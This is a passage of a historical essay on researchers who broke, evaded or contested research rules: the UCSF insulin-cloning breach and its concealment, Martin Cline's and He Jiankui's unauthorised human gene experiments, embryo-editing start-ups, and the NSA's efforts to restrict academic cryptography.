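Sometime between 16 and 19 March, Rutter telephoned DeWitt Stetten, an NIH deputy director who also chaired the advisory committee. Rutter testified years later that he had wanted to convey the fact without creating "a need to disclose". By his account, the two men decided against a formal report and agreed that the laboratory would destroy the clones. Ullrich said he did so on 19 March. However, Rutter and Goodman exchanged identical registered letters a few days later, in which they dated the destruction to 5 March. They also wrote that they had kept the purified DNA, since any danger lay in the bacteria, not the DNA.

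NIH certified a different plasmid, pMB9, on 18 April. On 9 May, Rutter sent *Science* a paper reporting that the team had cloned the insulin gene in pMB9. Rutter and Goodman announced the result at a press conference on 23 May, and the university applied for a patent on 27 May. The chairman of UCSF's biosafety committee heard rumours from a technician that month. He told the committee in June, but he knew too little for its members to see that anyone had broken the rules. NIH certified pBR322 on 7 July.

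The NIH office that administered the guidelines learned of the breach on 9 September, when Nicholas Wade, a reporter for *Science*, called to ask about it. His story appeared on 30 September. Within days, according to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations*, scientists in the field were asking how the California group had finished so quickly under the guidelines when a Harvard group was taking much longer. In November Rutter told a Senate subcommittee that the patent application did not rest on the pBR322 work and that commercial interests had not motivated the use of the plasmid. UCSF and NIH investigated and took no further action.

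Nobody disputes that the breach began as a mistake or that it endangered no one. Tests in May 1977 found pBR322 among the safest vectors available, and Cook-Deegan notes that the repeat experiment with the permitted plasmid was technically riskier. The concealment may have had larger consequences. Congress was considering strict laws that spring, and Cook-Deegan thinks news of the violation might have led to one, although prompt disclosure of an honest mistake could also have shown that the system worked. One observer who spent 95 days in Boyer's laboratory in this period wrote that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". That is one visitor's impression, but it is consistent with how readily Ullrich and Rutter relied on a telephone message.

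### University of California v. Eli Lilly

The matter came up again in 1990, when the University of California sued Eli Lilly for infringing its insulin patents. Lilly argued that the patents were unenforceable because the university had lied to the patent office about which plasmid its scientists had used. After a trial in Indiana, the district judge agreed in December 1995. He found that the breach was not necessarily deliberate before 4 February 1977 but was a knowing violation afterwards.

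The judge also found that the clones in the *Science* paper were the forbidden ones. Ullrich's notebook listed pBR322 clones numbered 113, 39 and 310, which started and stopped at the same points in the gene as three of the paper's four clones. The paper's fourth clone matched other pBR322 data. Gilbert, the witness who made this comparison, was hardly a neutral expert, since he had been racing UCSF for the gene in 1977. But Ullrich and the university's expert agreed that the fourth match was very unlikely to be a coincidence. The judge did not believe Rutter and Goodman's testimony that they had destroyed all the DNA, and he concluded that Rutter had not been candid with the senators.

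The university appealed. In *The Regents of the University of California v. Eli Lilly and Company*, decided in July 1997, three Federal Circuit judges reversed the ruling that the patents were unenforceable. An applicant can lose a patent for misconduct only by deceiving the patent office about something that mattered to whether it should grant the patent. The judges held that naming the wrong plasmid made no difference, because the method worked with either one, and that breaking the NIH guidelines made no difference either. They dismissed as speculation the argument that a laboratory following the guidelines might have applied later and lost the race for the patent. They did not need to decide whether the trial judge had the laboratory history right, though they wrote that pBR322 "appears to have been used".

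The university still lost the case. The appeals court upheld a separate finding that the patent claims at issue from 1977 were invalid, because the application described only the rat gene but claimed the human one as well. The breach led to years of litigation and embarrassment, but the university lost no patent because of it. Following the guidelines was not a legal condition of owning the results of the research, and NIH could have imposed a penalty in 1977 but chose not to.

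### A critic under investigation and a city ban

Charles Thomas, the outspoken critic at Harvard, fared worse in some ways than the UCSF scientists, although he had broken no guideline. The inquiry into his missing agreement with NIH began soon after the *Science* story. Thomas had completed many documents, and one agreement existed but had not reached NIH. Investigators blamed the confusion on NIH, Harvard and Thomas. They interviewed the people in his laboratory, and none said he had ever failed to follow the guidelines.

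Investigators found that Thomas had misled Harvard's biosafety committee. He wanted the committee to approve his laboratory for P3 work, although its ventilation was inadequate, and said that NIH was holding up his grants until the committee gave its approval. This was untrue, and Thomas admitted that he had "misspoken". Cook-Deegan calls this unethical but separate from the question of compliance. NIH let Thomas resume after a five-month freeze on his recombinant DNA grants, and he later left Harvard for another institution. Investigators had a reason to look closely at him because he complained in public, while Rutter and Goodman had said nothing and attracted no attention for six months.

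In 1976, after a public dispute over safety, the Cambridge city council also imposed a moratorium on recombinant DNA work at Harvard until the council and the citizens were satisfied that it could continue safely. The council lifted the moratorium in early 1977, after a committee of residents examined the question. Several other local governments passed similar measures. City ordinances could cover privately funded laboratories, which the NIH guidelines could not, and Fredrickson regarded a patchwork of local rules as one of the most serious threats of the period.

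### Loosening the rules

By early 1977 the advisory committee had started revising the guidelines. Fredrickson admits that the molecular biologists who wrote them should have consulted experts on infectious disease, who understood how unlikely the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was to become an epidemic germ. Other evidence also pointed to a lower risk. Biologists showed that bacteria exchange genes with other organisms in nature, so some of the feared combinations were not new. They also discovered that genes in animals and plants contain interruptions that bacteria cannot remove, which made it doubtful that a natural animal gene would work in a bacterium.

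NIH had given itself no procedure for changing the rules, however, and critics now insisted on hearings and environmental assessments, so the guidelines barely changed for two and a half years. The revised version, which took effect on 2 January 1979, exempted many experiments, lowered the containment for others, returned some decisions to local institutions and set out how NIH could relax the rules further or abolish them. Congress never passed any of the bills. Fredrickson had been responsible for the guidelines and had an interest in presenting the outcome as a success, but the feared hazards did not materialise, which supports him on the main point. Scientists had a reason to wait because NIH could relax the rules as evidence came in, which may partly explain why so few are known to have broken them.

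Historians are less satisfied with Asilomar than many scientists are. In a fiftieth-anniversary article, Yi notes that many accounts praise the scientists for stopping voluntarily, while critics object that a narrow group of experts treated a social question as a technical one. The organisers briefly considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who wanted to discuss eugenics and who should control the direction of research, but they did not. The conference also did not discuss commerce, though Stanford had already applied for its patent. Yi concludes that a broad moratorium that ignored commercial motives left some early researchers to make the sacrifices while others took the rewards. He also thinks the race at UCSF gives little support to the claim that patents would help enforce safety.

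The narrow agenda dealt with questions that could be tested, an advantage this criticism tends to overlook. Biologists could test whether a crippled bacterium survives outside the laboratory, and the results allowed NIH to relax its rules, whereas no experiment could have settled whether people should alter human heredity. Cook-Deegan makes a similar contrast with fetal research, where the dispute was moral and Congress fought over the same restrictions for more than twenty years. Leaving out the moral questions probably made agreement possible in three and a half days, but it also excluded much of what had worried Mertz. She had taken Signer's course as a student at MIT, and she later recalled that in 1971 she had been thinking less about tumours than about whether scientists should be developing genetic engineering at all.

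## Two human experiments done in breach of the rules: Martin Cline in 1980 and He Jiankui in 2018

Martin Cline knowingly broke the NIH guidelines in an experiment on patients, whereas the UCSF scientists had broken them by mistake and then hidden it. Cook-Deegan, who worked from NIH case files and Larry Thompson's book *Correcting the Code*, gives the fullest account of Cline's case.

Cline ran haematology at UCLA and wanted to treat inherited blood diseases by giving patients a working copy of the faulty gene. People with beta thalassaemia make too little beta globin, one of the proteins in haemoglobin. They need regular transfusions, which gradually overload the heart with iron.

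Two sets of American rules applied to Cline's experiment. The federal rules on human subjects required an institutional review board (IRB), a committee at his own university, to approve a study in advance. They covered all human-subjects research by institutions that had signed an agreement with the government, regardless of who funded it or where it took place. The NIH guidelines required a second local committee to approve experiments with recombinant DNA.

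### Fourteen months of review

Cline's team applied in May 1979, based on an experiment in mice. They had treated cells with DNA that carried the globin gene joined to a gene for resistance to methotrexate, a cell poison. After destroying the mice's bone marrow with radiation, they put in the treated cells and gave methotrexate to kill any cell that had not taken up the DNA. Even though this favored the treated cells, the mice made only a little globin, and only for a short time.

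The two UCLA committees at first deferred to each other. The team then got around the biosafety committee by reclassifying the DNA. They would cut it into fragments before using it, so that it no longer counted as recombinant. This arguably made the treatment worse, because chromosomes tend to take up such fragments in long repeated runs, which are harder to control, and nobody had tested the new version in animals.

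The IRB asked for outside experts. Cline resisted because he did not want competitors to learn his ideas, and he eventually got the right to keep direct rivals off the panel. All four consultants still judged the experiment premature.

Cline went abroad before the IRB had ruled. On 10 July 1980, at Hadassah University Hospital in Israel, he treated a 21-year-old woman. He mixed some of her cells with the DNA, irradiated part of her bone marrow to make room, and infused 700 million treated cells. He repeated the treatment the next day. On 15 and 16 July he treated a 16-year-old girl in Naples in much the same way, with less radiation. The IRB rejected his proposal a day later.

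Cline used intact recombinant DNA in both patients, because he had no facilities abroad for cutting it up and did not know how to do it himself. The reviewers at Hadassah had approved the experiment partly because he promised not to use recombinant DNA, so their approval did not cover what he did. He had also told both patients that he would not use it, and he misled his collaborators.

Rumours soon spread among haematologists. W. French Anderson, an NIH scientist who also hoped to do gene therapy, passed them on to John Fletcher, the bioethicist at NIH's hospital. Fletcher telephoned Cline, who was evasive and then denied having done the experiments. On 8 September the head of NIH's office for human research wrote to UCLA's chancellor to ask about them. The *Los Angeles Times* broke the story in October. Israel's Health Ministry had not known about the experiments until then, according to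 JTA's *Experiment in Genetic Engineering*, but its acting director general defended the treatment as an attempt to cure a dangerous illness.

The Harvard Crimson's *UCLA to Investigate Geneticist* (1980) reported that UCLA had asked Cline to step down temporarily as chief of his division. He later resigned his chairmanship. NIH ended several of his grants early. For three years he had to attach the investigators' report to any application for NIH money and to any proposal involving human subjects or recombinant DNA.

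Cline said he had acted in the patients' interests. Cook-Deegan judges this claim by the standard for "compassionate use", under which a doctor may try something unproven on a patient who has no better option, provided there is a plausible chance of benefit. Cline's experiment met neither condition. Doctors were already testing drugs that remove excess iron, and both patients later took them and lived for more than a decade. The chance of benefit was tiny, since Cline gave his patients no methotrexate and proportionally far fewer treated cells than the mice had received. He also did not wait for the results of his Italian collaborator's tests of whether the gene worked in human cells. The Israeli patient nearly died of a heart rhythm crisis soon after the experiment. Iron was the more likely cause, but the experiment's design made it impossible to be sure.

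### Gene therapy under national review

A month before Cline's trip, the heads of the main Protestant, Catholic and Jewish bodies in the United States wrote to President Carter that no government agency was adequately overseeing genetic engineering. A presidential bioethics commission studied the issue in response. Its report, *Splicing Life*, distinguished treatments that affect only the patient from germline changes, which descendants inherit. Representative Albert Gore held a House hearing on the report, where Cline defended his work.

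In 1984 NIH's recombinant DNA committee formed a working group on gene therapy, which drew up more than a hundred questions for anyone proposing a trial. A national committee now reviewed the science and ethics of each proposal in addition to the local committees, and by the end of 1996 it had considered 149. Cline had mainly broken the human subjects rules, but the chief effect of his breach was to bring gene therapy under the recombinant DNA guidelines. Some form of national review would probably have come anyway, since the clergy had complained before anyone knew about his patients, but the scandal made it harder to argue that local committees were enough.

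### He Jiankui and the edited embryos

Even if Cline's treatment had worked, his patients would not have passed its effects on to their children. He Jiankui (He is the family name), a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, altered embryos, so the resulting children could pass the changes on. He Jiankui used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen sequence, to disable CCR5, the gene for the protein through which HIV usually enters immune cells.

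A 2003 standard from China's health ministry barred fertility clinics from manipulating the genes of human eggs, sperm or embryos for reproduction, but it had no criminal penalty of its own. China also banned assisted reproduction for HIV-positive patients. In *The untold story of the 'circle of trust'* (2019), the journalist Jon Cohen describes the prohibitions on germline editing in China and many other countries as arguable and in some cases loosely worded. In early 2017 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that trials of germline editing "might be permitted" under strict criteria. He Jiankui's application for ethical approval cited the Academies' report, according to *CRISPR's China Crisis* in Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News.

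The experiment did not come close to meeting those criteria, which included the absence of reasonable alternatives. He Jiankui recruited couples in which the husband had HIV. Clinics can wash the virus from sperm, so the children were in no danger of catching it from their fathers. The edit was meant to protect them later in life and spare them the stigma their parents had suffered, but it exposed them to the risk that CRISPR would cut their DNA in the wrong places. He Jiankui knew about this risk. At a meeting in California in January 2017, he said that creating gene-edited people before solving the safety problems would be "extremely irresponsible behavior". Five weeks later he submitted his plan to a Shenzhen hospital.

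Eight couples enrolled. Twin girls were born in October 2018, and a second pregnancy produced a third child. The court later found that He Jiankui had forged ethical review documents. Chinese authorities also said that he had forged blood tests to evade the ban on treating HIV-positive patients, according to KFF Health News' *Scientist Who Caused Global Upheaval Over Genetically Edited Babies Sentenced In China*. The doctors who transferred the embryos did not know the embryos had been edited, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s gene-editing ‘Frankenstein’ jailed for three years in modified baby case*. Cohen noted in August 2019 that the Chinese investigators had published no proof of forgery and He Jiankui had admitted nothing. He pleaded guilty that December, which makes the forgery finding more credible, though the court heard the case in private.

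### The people who knew

He Jiankui did not keep his experiment secret from everyone. Ryan Ferrell, the publicist he hired, listed about sixty people outside the study who knew or suspected something about it. Michael Deem, He's doctoral supervisor at Rice University in Texas, sat in on a consent meeting. Williams, in *The US Scientists Who Knew About CRISPRed Babies*, notes a later report by the news site STAT that Deem regularly received data on the research subjects, which Deem denies. Rice investigated, and Deem left in 2020.

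Three Stanford scientists also had extensive contact with He Jiankui, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Could anyone have stopped gene-edited babies experiment?* (2018). One of them, the bioethicist William Hurlbut, tried to talk him out of the experiment. Another, Stephen Quake, had been He Jiankui's postdoctoral supervisor. Quake says he advised against the experiment and, when He Jiankui ignored this, urged him to get proper ethical approval. On hearing of the pregnancy, Quake replied, "Wow, that's quite an achievement!" Stanford later concluded that its researchers had taken no part in the experiment. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised He Jiankui's sequencing company, objected that the edit met no real medical need and asked not to be "kept in the loop".

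Francis Collins, then the director of NIH, said that those who knew had an ethical responsibility to speak up, though not a legal one. Hurlbut thought people had been unsure what to do. That is believable, since the project was in China and an American who objected had no obvious authority to report it to. In the Cline case, Anderson could take a rumour to an official down the corridor whose agency paid for Cline's research.

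He Jiankui planned to announce the births himself, in a scientific paper and an exclusive for the Associated Press. But he had posted a description of the trial in an official Chinese registry, where Antonio Regalado of *MIT Technology Review* found it. The story came out on 26 November 2018, the day before an international summit on genome editing opened in Hong Kong. In videos released that week, He Jiankui defended the work as a way to help families and rejected editing for intelligence or skin colour.

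### The sentence and the new Chinese law

On 30 December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000, according to China Daily's *He Jiankui gets 3 years for illegal human embryo gene-editing* (2019). Two collaborators from medical institutions in Guangdong received shorter terms, one of them suspended. The offence was illegal medical practice, and the court stressed that none of the three was qualified, so a licensed fertility doctor who did the same thing might have had a defence.

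China then made it a specific crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal. The law took effect in March 2021, with penalties of up to three years in prison in serious cases and up to seven in especially serious ones. The Civil Code, which took effect in January 2021, also requires research on human genes and embryos to respect health, ethics and the public interest. In 2024 the science ministry issued ethical guidelines that ruled out clinical research on germline editing for the time being.

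### What the two cases share

Both men stood to become famous for a world first. The Shenzhen court found that the defendants wanted fame and profit. In August 2017, He Jiankui had asked a business contact to find investors for a company offering "genetic medical tourism", based in China or in Thailand, where regulators might be friendlier. Ferrell doubts that wealth was the attraction. Fame seems more likely, since the ethics application for He's project compared it to the Nobel-winning invention of in vitro fertilisation (IVF).

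That comparison, together with the planned publicity, suggests that He Jiankui expected success to excuse the breach. The evidence that Cline thought so is weaker, because he denied the experiments when asked. But he treated his patients when he had every reason to expect the IRB to refuse.

Cline chose foreign hospitals whose reviewers relied on his word, while He Jiankui worked in his own country and used false documents. In both cases a local committee was checking the researcher's own description of his work, so stricter review of the paperwork would not have helped much if he was willing to lie in it.

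Denis Rebrikov, a molecular biologist in Moscow, was the next scientist to propose edited babies, and he did so in public. In June 2019 he told the journal *Nature* that he wanted to implant embryos with an edited CCR5 gene, this time for HIV-positive mothers, who can pass the virus on. He later turned to an inherited form of deafness and looked for deaf couples whose children would all be deaf. He began practising on eggs, but said that he would not start a pregnancy without official approval. In October 2019 Russia's health ministry said that clinical use would be premature. No approval followed, and nobody has reported a pregnancy.

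### Start-ups and embryo editing, 2025–2026

For about a decade, federal spending bills in the United States have included a rider that stops the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering trials that involve edited embryos. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) explains that this in effect makes it illegal to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, because a company needs FDA permission to test a new treatment on people. Privately funded editing of embryos in the laboratory remains legal.

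Much of the start-ups' work so far falls on the legal side of that line. Origin Genomics, a New York company founded by the entrepreneur Cathy Tie in March 2026, promises to work only in the United States under independent ethics review. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reports that the company was testing its method on cells in September. Preventive, a San Francisco company with $30 million from backers including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Brian Armstrong, the head of Coinbase, says it does only preclinical research. These are the companies' own statements, and the rules are easy to follow while the technique isn't ready for use. CRISPR often edits some of an embryo's cells and misses others, and a clinic can safely remove only a few cells to check.

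The clearest case of lobbying is Tie's previous company, Manhattan Genomics, which said on its website that it was advocating changes to the rider and to a separate ban on federal funding for embryo research. The rider is unusually easy to target because Congress has to renew it every year, so opponents need to get it left out only once. NPR (2025) reported that some observers thought the Trump administration's support for IVF and deregulation might help.

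Several people in the field have also discussed working abroad. Katherine Long of *The Wall Street Journal* told KQED's *Bay Area Startups Want to Make Genetically Engineered Babies* (2025) that Preventive was exploring work in the United Arab Emirates, where embryo editing is legal. She also reported that its executives had privately spoken of finding a willing couple. Preventive's founder, Lucas Harrington, called that inaccurate and said there would be no baby until research had shown the method was safe. Max Berry, co-founder of Nucleostream, told a 2025 meeting in Berkeley that a well-funded team could probably implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months. Bootstrap Bio, a Californian start-up, considered trials in Próspera, a lightly regulated zone in Honduras, though these were for adults.

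Starting an edited pregnancy in a country that permits it would count as relocation, and whether it broke any American rule would depend on how much of the work happened in the United States. No reporting up to the autumn of 2026 shows that any of these companies has started such a pregnancy. The Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against heritable editing, reports in *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies* that three professional and industry bodies for cell and gene therapy called in 2025 for a ten-year global ban on the practice. The Broad Institute, which licenses two of the newer and more precise editing methods, forbids its licensees to use them on the human germline.

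Lack of money and disputes between founders have so far stopped more of these companies than regulators have. WIRED's *Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil* reports that Bootstrap Bio ran out of funds in late 2025. Manhattan Genomics closed after about four months of operation, and its founders disagree about why. Eriona Hysolli objected to a separate Cayman Islands company of the same name that her co-founder, Tie, controlled. Tie says Hysolli knew about it from the start.

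## Academic cryptographers and the National Security Agency, 1977–1982

Unlike Martin Cline and He Jiankui, who knew that the rules applied to them, American academics who studied codes in the 1970s often could not find out whether any rule applied to their work. The National Security Agency (NSA), which deciphers foreign communications and protects the US government's own, had long had cryptography, the science of codes, almost to itself. When university researchers took it up, people at the agency tried to restrict their work through export law, patent law and influence over grants before asking for their cooperation.

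In traditional cryptography the sender and the receiver share one secret key, so they must first find a safe way to exchange it. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University proposed giving each person two related keys. The owner publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps the other, which is the only key that can decrypt it. This lets two strangers write to each other in secret. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT devised a practical version, known as RSA, in which the owner publishes the product of two large prime numbers. Multiplying the primes is easy, but nobody knew a quick way to recover them from the product.

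The NSA feared that foreign governments would adopt ciphers it could not break, or would learn that it was already breaking the ones they used. Open research might also expose weaknesses in American codes, and some of the agency's machines still in use dated from shortly after the Second World War, according to Wallerstein (1982) in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) quotes a declassified internal NSA history, according to which the agency "regarded the [Diffie-Hellman] technique as classified". The agency held this view even though it accepted that Diffie and Hellman had never seen classified material.

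### The Meyer letter

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, a member of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), wrote to warn the institute that it and its authors might be prosecuted for exporting information about encryption without a licence. The IEEE had published Hellman's papers and was sponsoring a symposium at Cornell University that October. Meyer listed the journal issues that contained Hellman's articles and added that "modern weapons technologies, uncontrollably disseminated, could have more than academic effect". He gave only his home address, but reporters at *Science* found that he worked for the NSA. The Senate intelligence committee later concluded that he had acted on his own initiative.

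Meyer's reading of the law had some basis. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which implement the Arms Export Control Act, listed cryptographic devices as munitions and required a licence to export "technical data" about a listed item. Telling a foreigner about it at an American symposium counted as export. Published information was exempt, but a footnote made authors responsible for obtaining any government approval they needed to publish. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), by the House Committee on Government Operations, cites a government contractor's observation that the rules stopped applying once somebody had published the information, but that publishing it might itself be a violation.

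Hellman took the letter to Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, and explained that he had tried to avoid offending the NSA, but its staff would not tell him which topics to leave alone. Schwartz found that neither the executive order on classified information nor the Atomic Energy Act covered unclassified work on codes. The arms export law might cover it if read broadly, but a prosecution might not survive a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. Schwartz therefore advised that Hellman and his students could legally publish, though he noted that Meyer disagreed. In SciLogs' *The Professor vs. the NSA*, Hellman recalls that Schwartz promised Stanford would defend him and appeal any conviction, but warned that "we can't go to jail for you".

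Two graduate students, Ralph Merkle and Stephen Pohlig, were due to present papers at Cornell that they had written with Hellman. Schwartz advised against it. The students were not Stanford employees, so the university might find it harder to justify paying their legal bills, and a long court case could ruin someone just starting a career. Both wanted to speak anyway until they talked to their families. On 10 October Hellman gave the talks while the students stood silently on the stage, and he asked the audience to treat his words as theirs. The government took no action.

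At MIT, Rivest, Shamir and Adleman had offered a technical report on their RSA system to anyone who sent a stamped, self-addressed envelope. *Scientific American* described the system in August 1977, a month after Meyer's letter, and 7,000 people asked for the report. MIT also routinely sent its cryptography results to the NSA, but only at the same time as it sent them to other experts for comment. This let the agency see new work early but not stop it from circulating.

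### Two secrecy orders

In the spring of 1978 the NSA turned to patent law, where its power was much clearer. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had invented a cipher device with help from a National Science Foundation (NSF) grant, and a university foundation had applied for a patent. On 21 April Davida received a secrecy order, issued at the NSA's request. The order gave no reason, end date or way to appeal, and disobeying it was a crime.

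Davida told a House hearing that the order was hard to comply with. He had first heard about it by telephone, while students waiting in his office listened. He was supposed to name everyone who had received his technical report, but his department might already have sent it to anyone who had asked. He worried that he would have to prove he had not leaked it himself.

The university's chancellor, Werner Baum, complained to the NSF, and newspapers across the country reported the story. The patent office withdrew the order on 15 June. Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director since July 1977, called the order a bureaucratic error by middle managers, because the material had already appeared in the open literature. He also argued that it had not interfered with academic freedom, because an inventor who seeks a patent intends to share the idea only for profit. Davida replied that the university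 would receive most of any profit and could spend it on research. The committee did not accept the mistake as an excuse, because the law makes the head of the agency responsible.

The second order went to three inventors in Seattle, led by Carl Nicolai, who had designed a cheap scrambler for telephone and radio conversations. Nicolai accused the NSA of planning "to limit the privacy of the American people". Inman had approved this order personally. His staff disagreed about whether the device was a threat, and he believed the agency should "err on the side of national security" in such cases. The patent office lifted the order in October 1978, and the inventors got their patent in 1980. Inman said they had used the dispute to advertise the scrambler.

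Because of the protests, the NSA could seek a secrecy order only if a board of its senior staff agreed. By 1980 the agency had only seven orders in force, six of them on inventions from the 1930s.

### The Justice Department's opinion

In May 1978, while Davida's order was still in force, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel sent the president's science adviser an opinion on the export rules that Meyer had cited. *Constitutionality Under the First Amendment of ITAR Restrictions on Public Cryptography* concluded that the rules were unconstitutional when applied to ideas that private scientists had developed themselves. The rules imposed a prior restraint, meaning they prevented speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts rarely allow this, and the rules lacked the safeguards that might have justified it. The lawyers thought compulsory prepublication review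 might be lawful if the government wrote precise guidelines and gave authors proper procedural protection.

The opinion favored Hellman and his colleagues, but nobody told them about it, and it stayed unpublished until a House subcommittee put it on the public record in February 1980. Inman disagreed with it and said it did not bind the NSA. He preferred a federal appeals court decision that had upheld the rules in a case about rocket and missile parts. But the court had upheld them by reading them narrowly, and the Justice Department's lawyers replied that the case did not settle the question for cryptographic ideas.

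In February 1980, the State Department issued guidance saying that the International Traffic in Arms Regulations did not cover basic theoretical research or require prepublication review. The rules still covered algorithms with an "advanced cryptologic application", which could have included RSA. In 1981 the government proposed a narrower version, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Constitutionality of the Proposed Revision of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* found that even this could be unconstitutional in some uses.

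### The dispute over grants

The argument over money had begun in 1975, when a researcher with ties to both agencies told an NSF official that only the NSA could legally fund cryptography. The official held up new grants until the NSF's lawyers reported, six days later, that they could find no such law. In April 1977 two NSA officials visited the NSF and suggested that a presidential directive gave them control of the field. The NSF's staff said they had already checked, and one of the visitors remarked that the NSA would have to get a law passed.

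The NSF agreed only to let the NSA comment on the technical quality of proposals. Three weeks later the NSA thanked the NSF for agreeing to consider the proposals' "security implications", and the head of the NSF division wrote a memorandum saying he had not agreed to that. Pierce (1984), in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, argues that the NSA had in effect gained control of NSF funding for cryptography. That seems too strong, given what happened to Adleman.

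In August 1980 the NSF told Adleman by telephone that it would not fund parts of his latest proposal. When he asked why, he learned only that it was an "interagency matter". Inman phoned the next day to say the NSA wanted to fund the work instead. Adleman refused, fearing that the agency might classify his results, and called the arrangement "a very frightening collusion between agencies". The story reached the front page of *The New York Times*. According to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996), the White House eventually decided that both agencies would continue to fund cryptography.

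The NSF approved Adleman's grant in December on the new condition that he report any result that might need classifying and delay its publication for up to 60 days while the government decided. MIT objected to the same wording in a grant for Rivest because it was already sending its results to the NSA. It negotiated a different version before Rivest received the money in September 1981.

### Inman's case for some control

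In October 1978, Inman gave *Science* the first press interview by any NSA director. In a speech the following January, he said the NSA still broke some foreign codes. If talented academics published work on the same problems, he argued, they would repeat some of the agency's successes, and foreign governments would improve their codes. He added that academics might also make the agency's own devices ineffective by discovering the principles behind them.

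The NSA's director did not want to stop private research, which he thought had public benefits. He wanted to restrict only a "central core" of information, with the government bearing the burden of proof, courts reviewing its decisions, and compensation for anyone who lost money. He complained that existing law gave him too little power, and said that he knew of no limit on publishing private research on cryptography within the United States. He thus conceded the point on which Meyer had based his threat to the IEEE.

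Outsiders could not check Inman's case, which weakened it. He told the House subcommittee of documented instances in which the country had lost vital information through publication, but said he could not describe them in public. The House intelligence committee had seen them. He also acknowledged that none of the academics' ideas so far had been new to the government. NSA staff were more worried about what the same people might discover in ten years' time.

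According to the NSA's history, Inman first proposed a law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, under which some information is secret from the moment anyone creates it. The bill was "dead on arrival", because Congress wanted fewer restrictions on trade and the Carter administration wanted to loosen the Pentagon's controls. Inman then turned to voluntary cooperation.

### Voluntary prepublication review

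The American Council on Education, an association of universities and colleges, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. Baum was its first chairman, and Davida represented the IEEE's Computer Society. The group did not seek security clearances for its members, so they had to assume that publication could sometimes harm the country. They voted seven to one to proceed on that assumption. The House committee complained in its December 1980 report that by mid-September the members had still not received the Justice Department's opinion.

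The group rejected a compulsory system, partly because it could not judge how much secrecy was needed and partly because it thought researchers would be more willing to cooperate with a voluntary one. Under the plan it recommended in 1981, the NSA would invite authors to send it their papers when they submitted them to journals. The agency would return the papers promptly and explain any changes it requested as far as it could. An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Even then the author and the journal could publish as they liked, whereas Gregory Breit's committee had relied on journal editors to hold fission papers back.

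Only Davida dissented. He thought it was too hard to separate basic research from knowledge that people could apply directly, and he had told the House hearing that microprocessors let an engineer turn a theoretical procedure into a working machine almost overnight. He also feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as proof that controls were necessary.

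By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers. It raised security concerns about two, and the parties settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction. The field then had a few dozen researchers who published fewer than 100 papers a year, so participation was substantial. In 1996 the National Research Council reported only a few requests for changes and no apparent long-term chilling effect on academic research. It described the review system as still in effect, but Inman recalled that it "fell apart" after about a decade as the uses of cryptography multiplied.

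Pierce judged as early as 1984 that voluntary review had failed, and proposed a law requiring limited review. The NSA was not entirely satisfied either. Its main worry was that a "blockbuster" paper, one reporting a radical breakthrough, might slip through and do serious damage.

The 46 papers do not include those that authors withheld before the system existed. Cipher Deavours, an editor of the journal *Cryptologia*, described three such papers to the House subcommittee. A Bell Labs scientist withdrew an article on breaking an obsolete cipher machine, evidently after a visit from NSA staff, and managers at Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory, stopped their scientists from submitting another. Deavours had sent the NSA his own paper on how Polish mathematicians attacked the German Enigma machine before the war. About three months later the agency asked him not to publish it because "it would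 hurt us". He was willing to agree but said he "wanted a decent reason". Deavours knew of two of the cases only at second hand, but his account suggests that some researchers would hold back a paper when the NSA asked, even without a formal procedure.

Inman had told Congress that no scheme would work unless the people it regulated agreed to it. The agency's threats relied on doubtful law and turned the press against it. Its request put almost no burden on authors, who could submit to a journal at the same time and ignore the NSA's advice. The earlier threats may still have helped, because a group that had seen two secrecy orders and heard talk of a law like the one covering atomic research had reason to prefer a voluntary system.

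The research continued anyway. Diffie and Landau, in *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy*, call the attempt to control it "a dramatic failure". Diffie was a party to the dispute, but the outcome supports him. Diffie and Landau add that export controls on encryption products worked much better and limited the use of strong encryption for decades, until pressures including the growth of the internet and Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit helped undermine them in the 1990s.

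Inman continued to warn about open science after leaving the NSA. In 1982, as deputy director of the Central Intelligence Agency, he said that scientific communication had caused a "hemorrhage" of military data to Cold War opponents. According to American Scientist, a National Academy of Sciences panel responded that the government should closely guard a few truly critical secrets and leave other scientific communication alone.

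Inman and Hellman both later had second thoughts. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that foreign governments had adopted strong encryption more slowly than he had feared, and that in hindsight he would have asked how soon the academics could make it available to protect American companies. Hellman still thought he would have done most of the same things, but he remembered telling himself "Forget about what's right" in the middle of the fight, and that way of deciding troubled him.

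## Encryption software and US export law, 1991–2000

The NSA could not control what academics published about codes, but the government could still control which encryption products left the country. Under the arms export rules that Joseph Meyer had cited in 1977, the State Department decided what counted as a munition, and the category was not limited to weapons. According to Diffie and Landau, the department mostly followed the NSA's advice on cryptography. Nearly all cryptography was military soon after the Second World War, and Foley (2019) remarks in *Regulating Contested Reality* that nobody really noticed the rules until ciphers became part of computer networks. By the 1990s the rules covered programs that anyone could run at home.

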